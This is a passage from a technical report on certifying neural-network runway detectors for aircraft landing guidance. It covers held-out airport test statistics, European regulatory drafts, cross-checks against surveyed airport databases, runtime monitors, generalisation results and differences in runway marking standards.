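Suppose a system performs acceptably at all 130 airports in a held-out set, about the number that LARD 2.0 reserves for testing. By the 3/*n* calculation used earlier for clean approaches, up to 2.3% of the airports that fit the description could still be unsuitable, or 23 out of 1,000. If 1% of airports have a troublesome feature, the chance that none of the 130 has it is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%.

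These figures also assume that the test airports are a random sample of all airports that fit the description. The busy airports in LARD 2.0 are not a random sample, and Bougacha and colleagues discarded pictures in which runway markings were missing or heavily degraded. Results from such a sample are weak evidence about runways with worn markings, even those that meet every written condition.

A held-out airport also stops being an independent test once engineers have studied the failures there and changed the description or the network in response. Balduzzi and colleagues include a check that developers have not used the test data for repeated rounds of training. An applicant who adds three parameters in succession may need three new sets of airports.

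Engineers will sometimes find an airport where the system performs badly and be unable to explain why. The regulator could still approve the description with that airport as a named exception, much as the FAA keeps a list of airports where captains need special qualifications. A few exceptions would be tolerable, but many would suggest that the description doesn't capture what the network responds to, which would strengthen the case for testing each airport.

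### What the European rules and the joint standard ask for

EASA published its proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA (2026) still called them a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. According to EASA's terms of reference, the rulemaking builds on the 2024 concept paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says the operational domain is one of the proposal's main subjects.

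The concept paper asks applicants to document how people will use the system, with particular attention to its operational domain, limitations and assumptions. It says that good training data requires a correct and complete operational design domain (ODD). The September paper asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

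This framework is general enough that an applicant could satisfy its wording with many different descriptions of an airport. More specific requirements may follow. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no person present.

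A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is developing the industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee presented a seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The presentation says that requirements for the whole system guide the network's performance and the quality of its data, but it doesn't discuss the ODD by name. The committee had about 1,800 comments to work through and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month.

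Both documents also restrict how much may depend on a network. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA will at first accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B, according to its concept paper, and the draft standard covers nothing above level C. A system that guides a fully autonomous aircraft would probably be excluded under both documents, however good its ODD, because undetected wrong guidance could be catastrophic. A display that advises a pilot might qualify, depending on its safety assessment.

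In the United States, Paul and colleagues have explored how to argue for a level A system, using their hypothetical runway alignment system as an example. The argument has to show that the system's intended behaviour is right, that the system behaves as intended, and that it does nothing else that is unsafe. It relies on a specification of "foreseeable operating conditions", which serves much the same purpose as an ODD, so an applicant taking this route would also have to decide which airport properties to include.

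## The case for checking the camera against an airport database

The third view is that the aircraft should check the network's output on every approach, because a written description of suitable airports may leave out something that affects the network. Surveyors have already measured the position, width and direction of most runways. An aircraft can carry those measurements, compare them with what its camera detects, and withhold guidance if the two disagree. A regulator could then approve the system wherever good survey data exist, even at airports missing from the training pictures.

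Part of the appeal is arithmetic. Guidance is dangerously wrong without warning only if the network makes a large error and the check misses it:

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{network wrong}) \times P(\text{check misses it} \mid \text{network wrong})$$

Suppose the network goes badly wrong on 1 in 100 approaches to unfamiliar airports, and the check misses 1 in 10,000 of those errors. Undetected errors then occur on one approach in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, an applicant could support the network's error rate with about 300 independent approaches, whereas showing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take three million. The check's miss rate depends mostly on geometry, which engineers can analyse and simulate.

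The hazard analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues supports this design. They rate undetected wrong guidance as catastrophic on the assumption that no independent monitor compares the guidance with data from other sensors. Because such a monitor can be ordinary software, a manufacturer could develop it to a higher assurance level than EASA will accept for a neural network. How much this would reduce the requirements on the network depends on how large an error the monitor could miss.

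### What airport databases hold

The Florida prototype needed only a small database with each runway's name, width, slope and the coordinates of both ends. Balduzzi and colleagues specified a conventional onboard database under DO-200B (ED-76A in Europe), the standard for processing aeronautical data.

An aerodrome mapping database is far more detailed. Esri's *Essential ArcGIS Aviation Airports vocabulary* describes it as a map of the whole airport, with runways, taxiways and buildings drawn as points, lines and polygons. Each feature has attributes such as surface type and slope. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE set out the requirements in DO-272 and ED-99.

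International rules quoted by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, allow two levels of quality, fine and medium, and mostly require accuracy that corresponds to fine. EASA's catalogue of aeronautical data lists accuracy and integrity separately. Integrity requirements are meant to prevent errors introduced after measurement, such as when a surveyor measures a width accurately but somebody mistypes it before it reaches the aircraft.

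Authorities normally publish planned changes on fixed dates 28 days apart, and issue notices about temporary changes in between.

These databases have two weaknesses for this purpose. An earlier edition of EUROCAE's *User Requirements for Aerodrome Mapping Information* lists their uses as surface movement, training, charting and planning, so its requirements were not written for landing guidance. The second weakness is that an airport's owner or operator normally supplies the surveyed threshold positions (Uganda Civil Aviation Authority, 2022), and a remote strip, where a camera would be most useful, may be the least able to pay for a new survey.

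### Finding the right runway in the picture

The first use of the database is to predict where the runway should appear in the camera image. Software takes the aircraft's approximate position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors, then projects the stored runway corners into the image. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for developing checks on very low-visibility landings, provides data for testing this method at six airports. It stores each runway's corners and edge lines and projects them into the image using the aircraft's true pose, so engineers can measure the distance in pixels between the detected and projected corners. Users design the monitor that performs the check themselves.

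A real aircraft doesn't know its true pose, so its prediction is less exact. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a sideways position error of 10 metres moves the predicted runway by about three pixels when the runway is three kilometres away, and a heading error of half a degree moves it by about eight. A 45-metre runway is only 13 pixels wide at that distance, so the prediction can't be used to check whether the detector has placed the edges accurately. But two parallel runways 200 metres apart would be 59 pixels apart, which is easily enough for the prediction to distinguish them.

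The second use, choosing between candidates, therefore needs only modest accuracy. The Florida prototype used GPS only to help select a runway before the landing began. Balduzzi and colleagues note that if software matches detections to the database, a false detection can pass only near a real runway. This check would rule out the river with two bridges that the prototype tracked between airports.

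A database check might not have helped on two approaches during the second flight, when the prototype tracked something near the runway but outside it and gave wrong guidance. An object that close might pass a loose location check. To catch it, the system has to compare positions more closely, which requires information about scale.

### Why the camera needs a stored width

The earlier formula for a runway's width in pixels, *w* = *fW*/*d*, comes from similar triangles: light from the runway's two edges forms a triangle inside the camera with the same shape as the one outside. The picture supplies only *w*, so to find the distance *d* the system has to replace the true width *W* with a stored width *W*ₛ:

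$$\hat d = \frac{f\,W_s}{w} = d\,\frac{W_s}{W}$$

The camera constant and the pixel width cancel out, so any percentage error in the stored width becomes the same percentage error in distance, however good the camera and the network are. If the database lists a 32-metre-wide runway as 30 metres wide, the estimated distance is 30/32 of the true one, or about 6% too short. At three kilometres the error is 188 metres.

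The estimated height shrinks by the same factor, so the angle between the aircraft and the threshold stays correct. On the first approach to runway 12R at Vero Beach, Florida, for example, the prototype slightly underestimated both distance and height, while its glide path angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. Balduzzi and colleagues traced the error to a slightly wrong runway width in the database, so retraining the network could not have fixed it. In their appendix, they attribute similar errors on 12L to wrong stored dimensions.

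If the database lists a runway as narrower than it is, the aircraft seems lower than it is. Listing the runway as too wide is more dangerous, because the aircraft is then lower than the system reports. In both cases the error is a constant fraction of the remaining distance, so it shrinks as the aircraft descends.

Using the wrong entry is much worse than using a slightly inaccurate one. Runway 12L is 23 metres wide, so a system that tracked 12L while using the width of 12R would overestimate the distance by 39%. Assuming a standard width would also cause large errors, because the runways in *PASS* range from about 30 metres wide at Mykonos to 61 metres at Los Angeles. A system that assumed 45 metres everywhere would estimate distances about 51% too long at Mykonos and 26% too short at Los Angeles.

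Slope also matters, because the camera measures height relative to the plane of the runway. If a runway rises by 1%, that plane is 30 metres below the threshold at a point three kilometres back along the approach. Without a correction, the system would report the aircraft about 30 metres too high there.

Bougacha and colleagues started with an open database of runway corners and found that its positions were usually a few metres out, and sometimes more where an airport had repainted its markings or the satellite imagery was misaligned. For each source of imagery, they placed a virtual camera above every threshold, looking straight down, and discarded views with unclear markings. A detector then found the two corners of the threshold, and software converted their pixel positions into coordinates. They made a separate database for each source because the same coordinates fell in different places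 in different imagery.

An aircraft looking at a real runway would not have the problem of misaligned imagery, and certified survey data should be better than an open database. Still, the example shows that data can be good enough for one use and not for another. At three kilometres, a three-metre shift moves the predicted runway by less than a pixel, which hardly affects the choice between runways. But if the two threshold corners of a 32-metre runway are each three metres out in opposite directions, a width calculated from them is wrong by 19%, so a separately surveyed width is safer.

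Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate width and slope from onboard sensors instead of using the database. If satellite navigation supplies the distance *d*, the formula gives the width as *W* = *wd*/*f*. However, a camera distance calculated from that width would depend on the satellite position, so the system could no longer use one as an independent check on the other.

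### Comparing the camera with satellite navigation

Once it has a scale, the camera system can calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway and compare the result with the position from satellite navigation. The version described in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* gives less weight to runway corners whose predicted positions are more uncertain.

The comparison has to tolerate the camera's ordinary errors, which are mostly along the line of approach, or the system would withhold guidance too often. In Theau and Ducoffe's test, a 200-metre limit applied to each picture would have rejected about half of them. Averaging over many pictures helps only if the errors vary from one picture to the next.

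Sideways errors are usually much smaller, so the limit can be tighter in that direction. If the camera system has locked on to a parallel runway 200 metres away, it will report that the aircraft is on the centreline, while the satellite position will be 200 metres to the side of the intended runway's centreline. Cockpit alerts against wrong-surface landings already do a similar check without a camera, comparing the satellite position with stored runway locations.

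An aircraft with such a good satellite position may not need the camera, and Garmin's system already lands mainly by GPS. Supporters can answer that satellite signals can be jammed or spoofed (imitated by false broadcasts), and that the camera would reveal a false position. But a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong. If the system withholds guidance whenever they disagree, a false satellite signal also deprives the crew of the camera, which was supposed to be the backup.

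A jammed signal causes the opposite problem: the camera still works, but the check has gone.

An inertial navigation system can cover a short loss of satellite positioning by measuring the aircraft's accelerations and rotations and using them to update its last reliable position. A system that drifts by one nautical mile per hour would drift about 46 metres during a 90-second approach, a small enough error to tell many parallel runways apart. But small aircraft often carry cheaper sensors that drift much faster, and jamming may begin long before the approach, which gives the error more time to grow.

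### A check that needs no satellite signal

A landing system can also use the database to check whether the detected runway has the right shape. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) borrows the method from satellite receivers. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree on one position.

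In the runway version, a network marks the runway's four corners in the picture and estimates its uncertainty about each. Software finds the pose that best fits those marks to the known corners, then projects the known corners into the picture from that pose. It divides the gap between each mark and its projected corner by the network's estimated uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. If the total exceeds a limit, the system rejects the picture.

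The runway's four corners give eight image coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two numbers for the check. In effect, these test whether the marked shape could be a rectangle seen in perspective and whether its length and width are in the right proportion. When Valentin and colleagues simulated a far end misplaced by 184 metres, the totals were clearly separate from the normal ones. On a three-kilometre runway, that is about 6% of the length. A stored width that is wrong by 6% would distort the proportions by about as much, so the check should also catch some database errors.

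The check can't detect an error that looks like a different pose. If the network places all four corners 20 pixels too far to the right in a LARD 2.0 picture, the fit can explain almost all of the error by turning the aircraft's nose about 1.3 degrees to the left. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as errors at the four corners become more correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated. It also can't distinguish two parallel runways with the same proportions. The runways at Vero Beach differ enough to tell apart, because 12L is about 46 times as long as it is wide and 12R about 70 times.

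The check also relies on the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be poor at an unfamiliar airport. Valentin and colleagues split their LARD pictures at random, so most of the runways in the validation pictures had probably appeared in training. On runways excluded from training, Daedalean found only 27% of threshold errors within one standard deviation, as would happen if errors were about 2.9 times as large as the network predicted. If corner errors grew by the same factor, a limit designed to reject 1 in 1,000 normal pictures would reject about 44% of them.

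Rejecting too many pictures is safer than accepting wrong ones, but a system that rejects nearly half its pictures may give no useful guidance. The applicant therefore still has to measure performance at held-out airports. With the database, those tests need to show that the system is available often enough, rather than that large errors almost never happen.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large an error the shape check could miss. A protection level is a limit that the error should exceed only with a stated small probability, even if the check misses one faulty measurement. The aircraft stops using the system if the protection level is higher than the largest error that is safe for the operation.

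The simulation used a 50-metre-wide runway and a high-resolution camera, with a typical error of one pixel in each corner coordinate and a permitted risk of one in 100,000. The table shows the results two kilometres from the runway.

| Direction of error | Attitude calculated from the picture | Attitude supplied by another sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Along the approach | Over 700 m | Under 140 m |
| Sideways and in height | 24 to 52 m | About 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height |

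The improvement in the second column is encouraging because inertial sensors can supply attitude without satellites. The calculation treats that attitude as exact, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

With only four corners, the method can allow for just one faulty corner at a time. A network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway would probably misplace all four. Adding points along the runway's edges lets the method cover more faults and tightens the limits. At one kilometre, the along-track limit falls from over 400 metres with four points to under 26 metres with 30. Those figures assume that the points' errors are independent, but neighbouring points on the same painted edge are likely to be wrong together, so 30 points may help only as much as far fewer independent ones.

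Bruvik and colleagues also had to assume how often the network badly misplaces a corner, and chose 1 in 10,000. Engineers can take satellite fault rates from years of monitoring, but no such record exists for runway networks, and the rate could well be higher at unfamiliar airports. The calculation behind the third view therefore still depends on an error rate that only testing across airports can establish.

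### Recognising an airport from stored pictures

A database can also hold pictures. NASA researchers Schubert, Moore and colleagues tested this in *Machine Vision for Airport Runway Identification*, using 19 approach videos from nine locations. They chose 85 points along the approaches and stored up to four pictures for each. As a new video played, software looked for matches, and each matching picture raised the estimated probability that the aircraft was at the corresponding approach point.

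In clear weather, the method distinguished airports very well. It recognised a night approach to Frankfurt with high confidence in nearly every frame. It also told apart the airports at Fairmont and Bridgeport in West Virginia, which matters because an aircraft once landed at the wrong West Virginia airport. But on one approach in fog, its confidence was high in only 20% of frames.

Matching pictures from one approach to pictures from another worked reliably only in good visibility, with the same kind of sensor and the same lighting. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the method could not be the sole backup for navigation. They expected that a working database would need pictures from several times of day and different seasons, and would have to be updated after major construction.

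A database of pictures would bring back much of the work of approving airports by name, because every airport would have to be photographed repeatedly. Surveyed runway corners are valid day and night and in every season. One advantage of pictures is that they show the surrounding landscape, which can distinguish between airports whose runways have the same shape.

### Whether the detector will find what the database predicts

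Using the database to help the network can weaken the check. Suppose the software uses the database to predict where the runway will appear in the picture and passes only that cutout to the network. The Florida prototype's extractor was designed for cutouts that contain a runway, and it returns six runway measurements for any input. If the prediction is wrong and the cutout shows a taxiway, the extractor may still report a runway there. The camera and the database would then appear to agree, even though the database had determined which part of the picture the network received.

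The simplest remedy is to keep the database out of the network's input. Valentin et al. and Bruvik et al. both use the known runway shape only after the network has marked the runway's corners. The detector must then search the whole image, which takes more computation and may produce more false detections. The software can discard detections far from any stored runway. Monitors that use no map can reject others, for example by checking a box's position and proportions, as Dario et al. describe.

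A designer who does want to guide the network with the database could measure the bias by replaying a recorded approach with the stored runway shifted 100 metres to one side. If the reported runway stays where the pavement is, the camera is still providing independent evidence, but if it moves with the database entry, agreement between the camera and the database means little. Nobody seems to have published such a test for runways, although it would need no new flights and an applicant could repeat it at every airport with recorded approaches.

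## How detectors perform at airports left out of training

All three views of approval depend on how much accuracy a network loses at airports outside its training data. If the loss is small everywhere, approval by written description looks reasonable. If the loss is large but similar across airports, engineers can measure it and allow for it. The hardest case is a network that works well at most new airports and badly at a few, because its average score will be high but won't reliably predict its accuracy at any particular airport.

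### Why a random split hides the problem

A random split of video frames lets a network score well from memory, because almost every test frame can have a neighbouring frame in the training set. Balduzzi and colleagues recorded six frames a second and used about 85% of their pictures for training. With a random split at that ratio, each of a test frame's two neighbours has an 85% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.15², or about 98%.

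Holding back larger units gives a harder and more useful test.

| What engineers hold back | What is new to the network | What the score can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Almost nothing | More frames from the same flights |
| Whole approaches | The flight path and often the light and weather | New flights to known runways |
| Whole runways | The markings and the view along the approach | New runways, perhaps at known airports |
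| Whole airports | The surrounding landscape as well | New airports similar to those in the test |

In *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021), Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues used ten videos of real landings at Stockholm Skavsta Airport. They held back whole videos for testing, which was sensible for such a small collection. Because all the videos showed one airport, the scores cannot be used to predict performance at other airports.

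Dario and colleagues held back whole runways for validation, but a validation runway could still be the opposite end of a training runway, with the same pavement and surroundings. Their images came from the original LARD dataset, which covers airports with a single strip and counts each end as a separate runway. Bougacha and colleagues avoided this overlap in LARD 2.0 by splitting the data by airport.

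The choice of split also affects decisions made during training. In Balduzzi and colleagues' first experiment with their runway detector, the error on training pictures fell while the error on validation pictures rose, a sign that the network was memorising. They tried a simpler network, changed how far each training step moved the parameters, and added more altered copies of the training pictures. By the fourth experiment the two errors nearly matched. Such a match is evidence that a detector will work at new airports only if the validation pictures come from airports left out of training.

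### Networks trained at one airport

In its account of Wayfinder, the project that taught an aircraft to find the runway by camera, Airbus's Acubed warned that a network trained on only one runway "will overfit to that runway and fail to generalize". Overfitting means memorising the training examples. The team started with pictures from a few landings at Toulouse-Blagnac, and people had labelled only a small fraction of them. While waiting for more, the engineers generated approaches to various airports in the X-Plane flight simulator.

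Acubed did not report how much performance fell at a second airport. An experiment by Lindén and colleagues, from Saab and Mälardalen University, comes closer to isolating that drop. They trained detectors on 8,000 X-Plane pictures of approaches to Lisbon, using aircraft positions recorded from real flights. Every training picture was set at 2 p.m. under a clear sky, with the aircraft level and aligned with the runway.

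The researchers then changed one condition at a time in separate test sets. They varied the time of day from 06:30 to 19:00, the roll by up to 7 degrees either way, the pitch by up to 10 degrees, the heading by up to 20 degrees, and the clouds. For the last two sets, they moved the approaches to Hamad International Airport in Doha and to Paris Orly. They concluded that the airport's location was the most critical parameter to vary.

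This is good evidence that the airport itself matters, because the pictures all came from the same simulator and differed in little else. It is weaker evidence of how much the airport matters, because the ranking depends on how widely the researchers varied each condition, and they left out night and fog. A network trained at one airport is also an extreme case that no applicant would propose for general use.

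### Real pictures from 14 airports

The most detailed public comparison on real pictures is still the one Daedalean published with the FAA in 2021. Its engineers labelled more than 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, added about 30,000 synthetic ones, and tested the runway extractor on several validation sets of about 2,000 pictures each.

The table shows errors in the vertical coordinate of the vanishing point. The gap between that point and the threshold depends on the approach angle, so these errors can shift the glide path the system reports.

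| Validation pictures | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real frames held back from training | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| New approaches at Buochs | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| New approaches at Valkaria | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| New approaches at Brno | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways excluded from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

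At Buochs and Valkaria, the network was almost as accurate on a new approach to a familiar runway as on random frames. On excluded runways, the median error in locating the vanishing point was about ten times as large, and the 95th percentile about 17 times. The threshold errors given earlier were nearly the same size. Both errors may come from the same mistake, because misplacing the vanishing point would change both if the software measures the distance to the threshold from that point.

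The angle estimates worsened less. The median error in the bisector angle, for example, rose only from 0.6 to 1.0 degrees. But the error in the left-right angle, to which the calculated position is fairly sensitive, rose from 0.4 to 1.7 degrees, and Balduzzi and colleagues wanted further analysis of it.

The network's estimates of its own accuracy were also poor. On the excluded runways, only 23% of these errors fell within the network's predicted standard deviation, against the expected 68%. Besides being large, the errors were not centred on zero, which makes them harder to remove. A filter can average away errors that vary from frame to frame, but not an offset that lasts the whole approach.

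Brno, a training airport, also scored 23%, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the poor estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues suggested reducing memorisation by collecting pictures of more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training pictures more aggressively.

A tenfold loss may not be typical. The figures were taken after 275 rounds of training, when a run could last 1,000, so a later version may have done better. The excluded runways supplied only 2,000 pictures, about four approaches' worth of video at roughly 540 frames per approach. Those pictures could come from only a few runways, so one runway where the detector did very badly could account for much of the difference. The data are also five years old and come from a company that was still designing its system.

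### Seven approaches at Vero Beach

At Vero Beach, the airport absent from its training data, the Florida prototype tracked the runway in two of four approaches to 12L and all three approaches to 12R. A parallel runway caused both failures, during which the prototype reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance.

The detector did better on 12R, even though the conditions there were harder. The approaches to 12L were flown in the middle of the day in clear weather with scattered clouds. The second flight, to 12R, left shortly after six in the evening, and the first few approaches had the sun in the picture, with severe glare. One of them also included deliberately sharp turns. If the unfamiliar airport had been the main difficulty, the detector would have been at least as likely to struggle on 12R as on 12L.

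The flights can't settle the matter, however. On the same day, the prototype tracked the runway in all four approaches to Sebastian's runway 10, which was in its training data, apart from brief losses during sharp turns. That makes 11 approaches and two failures, both at Vero Beach. If the failures had fallen at random among the 11, both would have been at Vero Beach 38% of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{7}{2}}{\binom{11}{2}} = \frac{21}{55} \approx 0.38$$

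The record of the second flight is also inconsistent. Captions in the appendix place all nine charted approaches at runway 12R, including the two in which the prototype gave wrong guidance. The main account, which is more detailed and probably right, places only the first three at 12R and the other six at Sebastian's runway 23. If it is right, the prototype gave wrong guidance at a runway with two approaches in the training set, so that small amount of data was not enough to prevent the errors.

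Repeated landings at Vero Beach could not have helped the prototype either, because its network did not learn from the approaches it flew.

### Larger tests on synthetic pictures

More recent tests cover far more airports but use synthetic images. The FAA's July 2026 study by Paul and colleagues doesn't show how detectors perform at unfamiliar airports, because its networks were trained on a single simulated runway and its tests varied the light rather than the airport.

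LARD 2.0 is the largest test by number of airports. The detector whose scores appeared earlier was trained on runways within the ODD at half of the 260 airports. It scored an mAP50 of 0.967 on 53,610 views of such runways at the other half. The score fell to 0.81 when a box had to reach an IoU of 0.75 to count as correct. In synthetic pictures, finding a runway at an unfamiliar busy airport in fair weather therefore seems largely solved, but placing the box precisely remains a problem.

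Bougacha and colleagues report no score for the training airports, so it is unknown how much worse the detector performs at new ones, if at all. If it would also score 0.97 at the training airports, the change of airport makes almost no difference, but if it would score 0.995 there, it misses or misplaces several times as many runways at new airports.

An average score can also hide complete failure at a few airports. Suppose a detector worked perfectly at 126 of 130 airports and found no runways at the other four. If each airport's pictures contained the same number of runways, the detector would find 97% of all runways, and its mAP50 would be about 0.97. A regulator would therefore want to see the score for each airport.

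However the data are split, both sides must be scored by the same rule. Bougacha and colleagues trained another detector on runways within the ODD and slightly outside it. It scored 0.967 when detecting either kind counted as correct, but 0.870 when detecting a runway outside the ODD counted as a false detection. The scoring rule alone can therefore change the score by almost 0.1, which could easily hide a real difference between familiar and unfamiliar airports.

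The same dataset can be used to compare the effects of new airports and new imagery. Bougacha and colleagues trained 11 more detectors on different combinations of five image sources: three collections of satellite imagery and aerial maps, and two flight simulators. One of these, the X-Plane detector described earlier, was tested only on airports left out of training. It did poorly only on pictures from other sources, so its errors came from the new style of picture rather than the new airports.

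A real camera would be another source that none of these detectors had trained on. It is somewhat encouraging that detectors trained on four of the five sources did nearly as well as the one trained on all five, even on the source they had missed. Acubed reported that its own network, trained only on synthetic pictures, did surprisingly well on real ones, but it published no score. Its engineers had tuned the simulated pictures to resemble those from their camera, which may explain why the network did better.

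Dario and colleagues trained a smaller detector on much less data, using 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways from the dataset by Ducoffe and colleagues. They tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. At an IoU of 0.7, about 87% of its boxes were correct (a precision of 0.869), and it found about 78% of the runways (a recall of 0.781).

When a distant runway's box is ten pixels wide, a sideways shift of 1.8 pixels is enough to fail this IoU requirement. The misplaced box then counts as both a false detection and a missed runway. Misplaced boxes cannot explain all the errors, though, because a recall of 0.781 on 2,212 runways means about 484 misses, while the precision implies only about 260 incorrect boxes. At least 220 runways, about a tenth of the total, must have had no accepted box.

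Some of the test pictures lay outside the intended approach cone, but they were not the main cause of the detector's errors. Dario and colleagues added monitors, one of which used the aircraft's position and orientation to reject 20.5% of the pictures. The detector made errors on 20.2% of all the pictures and on 19.6% of those that remained.

It is unclear whether LARD 2.0's higher score comes from its larger number of training airports, because the two tests differ in many other ways, including the network, the length of training, the scoring rule and the sources of imagery. Dario and colleagues also give no matching score on the 22 training runways.

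Both missing comparisons would be easy to make, because Bougacha and colleagues have published their detectors and the software that generates the pictures. An engineer could generate new views of the training airports, score a detector on them, and subtract its score at the held-out airports to find the drop in score. Training further detectors on 10, 30 and 100 airports, with the same total number of pictures each time, would show how quickly that drop shrinks as airports are added. If the score at held-out airports were still rising at 100, the applicant would have good reason to add more airports to the training data.

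### How many airports a test needs

If a system passes at all *n* randomly chosen airports, it could still fail at up to about 3/*n* of all airports, by the rule used earlier. This limit rises quickly if the system fails at any airport in the test.

| Airports tested | Upper limit if none fail | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 30% | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
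| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |

Airbus airliners use nearly 4,000 airports, according to Acubed, so a 2.3% limit on the share of airports where a detector fails would allow about 90 such airports. LARD 2.0 has not shown that its detector meets even that limit, because a detector can have a high average and still fail at some airports.

Having 90 bad airports might be acceptable if the system withholds guidance there, as it did on 12L, because the crew loses only a convenience and lands another way, but 90 is far too many if the system gives wrong guidance without warning. An applicant should therefore count the two kinds of failure separately and set a much stricter limit for wrong guidance.

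More pictures of each airport do not lower these limits. A few dozen pictures may be too few to decide whether the system passes at an airport, and more pictures help the applicant judge that. Once the result is clear, another thousand pictures do not change the limits, because they depend on *n*, the number of airports tested, and the regulator is concerned about airports outside the test.

The performance guarantee that Balduzzi and colleagues worked out shows what happens when each picture counts as a separate observation. They divided each error by the network's stated uncertainty and asked how far the average over all future pictures could lie from the average in the test. The margin is

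$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *σ* is the spread of these scaled errors, *δ* is the accepted chance of an unlucky test set, and erf⁻¹ is a standard function related to the bell curve. They assumed a spread of at most 5, a value of *δ* below one in 100 million, and, for the sake of the example, a million test pictures. The margin is then only 0.029 of a stated standard deviation.

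That figure holds only if the million pictures are independent. If instead every picture from an airport shared the same error, a million pictures from 14 airports would amount to 14 observations, and the same formula would give a margin of 7.7 standard deviations. The true figure is somewhere between the two, but the first is certainly too optimistic for predicting performance at a new airport.

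Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their calculation because its errors were noticeably biased, most likely for lack of training data, and would have shifted the predicted glide path. This was a fair choice for an illustration, and they disclosed it, but a million pictures of the remaining runways would not reveal a bias like that one. They estimated that collecting a million pictures would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, plus about six weeks of labelling by 20 people. An applicant who flew those hours at a handful of familiar airports would learn very little about unfamiliar ones.

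Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If a test has *A* airports with *m* pictures each, the number of independent pictures it is worth is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{A\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*ρ* measures how strongly results at the same airport are correlated, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. LARD 2.0's test set has about 412 runway views for each of 130 airports. If *ρ* were 0.1, those roughly 53,600 views would give as much information as about 1,270 independent ones. Doubling the number of views per airport would raise this to only about 1,290, while doubling the number of airports would raise it to about 2,540.

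Altered copies of training pictures have much the same limitation, because they still show the same airports. Daedalean's engineers cropped, rotated, brightened and mirrored their pictures to produce about 100 million training examples. Mirroring probably helps somewhat, because it moves a river or hangar to the other side of the runway, which makes that landmark less useful as a clue.

To detect very low failure rates, an applicant would have to test almost every airport. For example, a 95% chance of including one particular bad airport among 4,000 requires testing 3,800 of them.

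## How runway markings and dimensions differ between countries

An applicant could rely on fewer test airports if runways looked alike everywhere, and international standards make them more alike. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, publishes these standards in *Annex 14* (2018) to its founding convention. Countries must either follow the standards or report that they don't. The annex also contains recommendations, which are weaker.

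Each country then writes its own rules. *Aerodrome Design and Operations* (2022), from Malaysia's aviation authority (CAAM), draws mainly on Annex 14 and makes any breach an offence. The FAA's *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020) is voluntary unless federal grants or passenger facility charges pay for the work, so a private strip that receives no such money can mark its runway differently. For certificated airports, following the standards is one accepted way to meet federal requirements.

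### Which markings a runway must have

ICAO and the FAA both class paved runways by the kind of approach aircraft make to them. On a visual runway, which ICAO calls "non-instrument", pilots line up by eye. Crews can fly instrument approaches to non-precision and precision runways. The FAA asks for the full precision markings where the approach permits landing in visibility below three-quarters of a mile (1.2 kilometres). ICAO also gives each runway a code number from 1 to 4, which rises with the runway length the intended aircraft need. Code 3 starts at 1,200 metres.

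| Marking | Where ICAO requires it (2018 edition) | Where the FAA specifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and centreline | All paved runways | All paved runways |
| Threshold stripes | Instrument runways; visual runways of code 3 or 4 with international commercial flights | Instrument runways; visual runways with faster aircraft or international commercial flights |
| Aiming point | Instrument runways of code 2 to 4 | Precision runways; other instrument runways of at least 1,280 m; visual runways of that length with faster aircraft |
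| Touchdown zone | Precision runways of code 2 to 4 | Precision runways |
| Side stripes | Any paved runway whose edges contrast poorly with the ground; recommended on all precision runways | Precision runways; others where part of the pavement may not be usable as runway |

A short visual runway can therefore comply with both rulebooks with only a number and a centreline painted on it. Runway 12L at Vero Beach, the visual runway where the Florida prototype struggled, needs threshold stripes only if it serves faster aircraft or international commercial flights.

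When the two ends of a runway belong to different classes, the FAA has the airport mark each end for its own class. A written description of a runway should therefore treat each landing direction separately.

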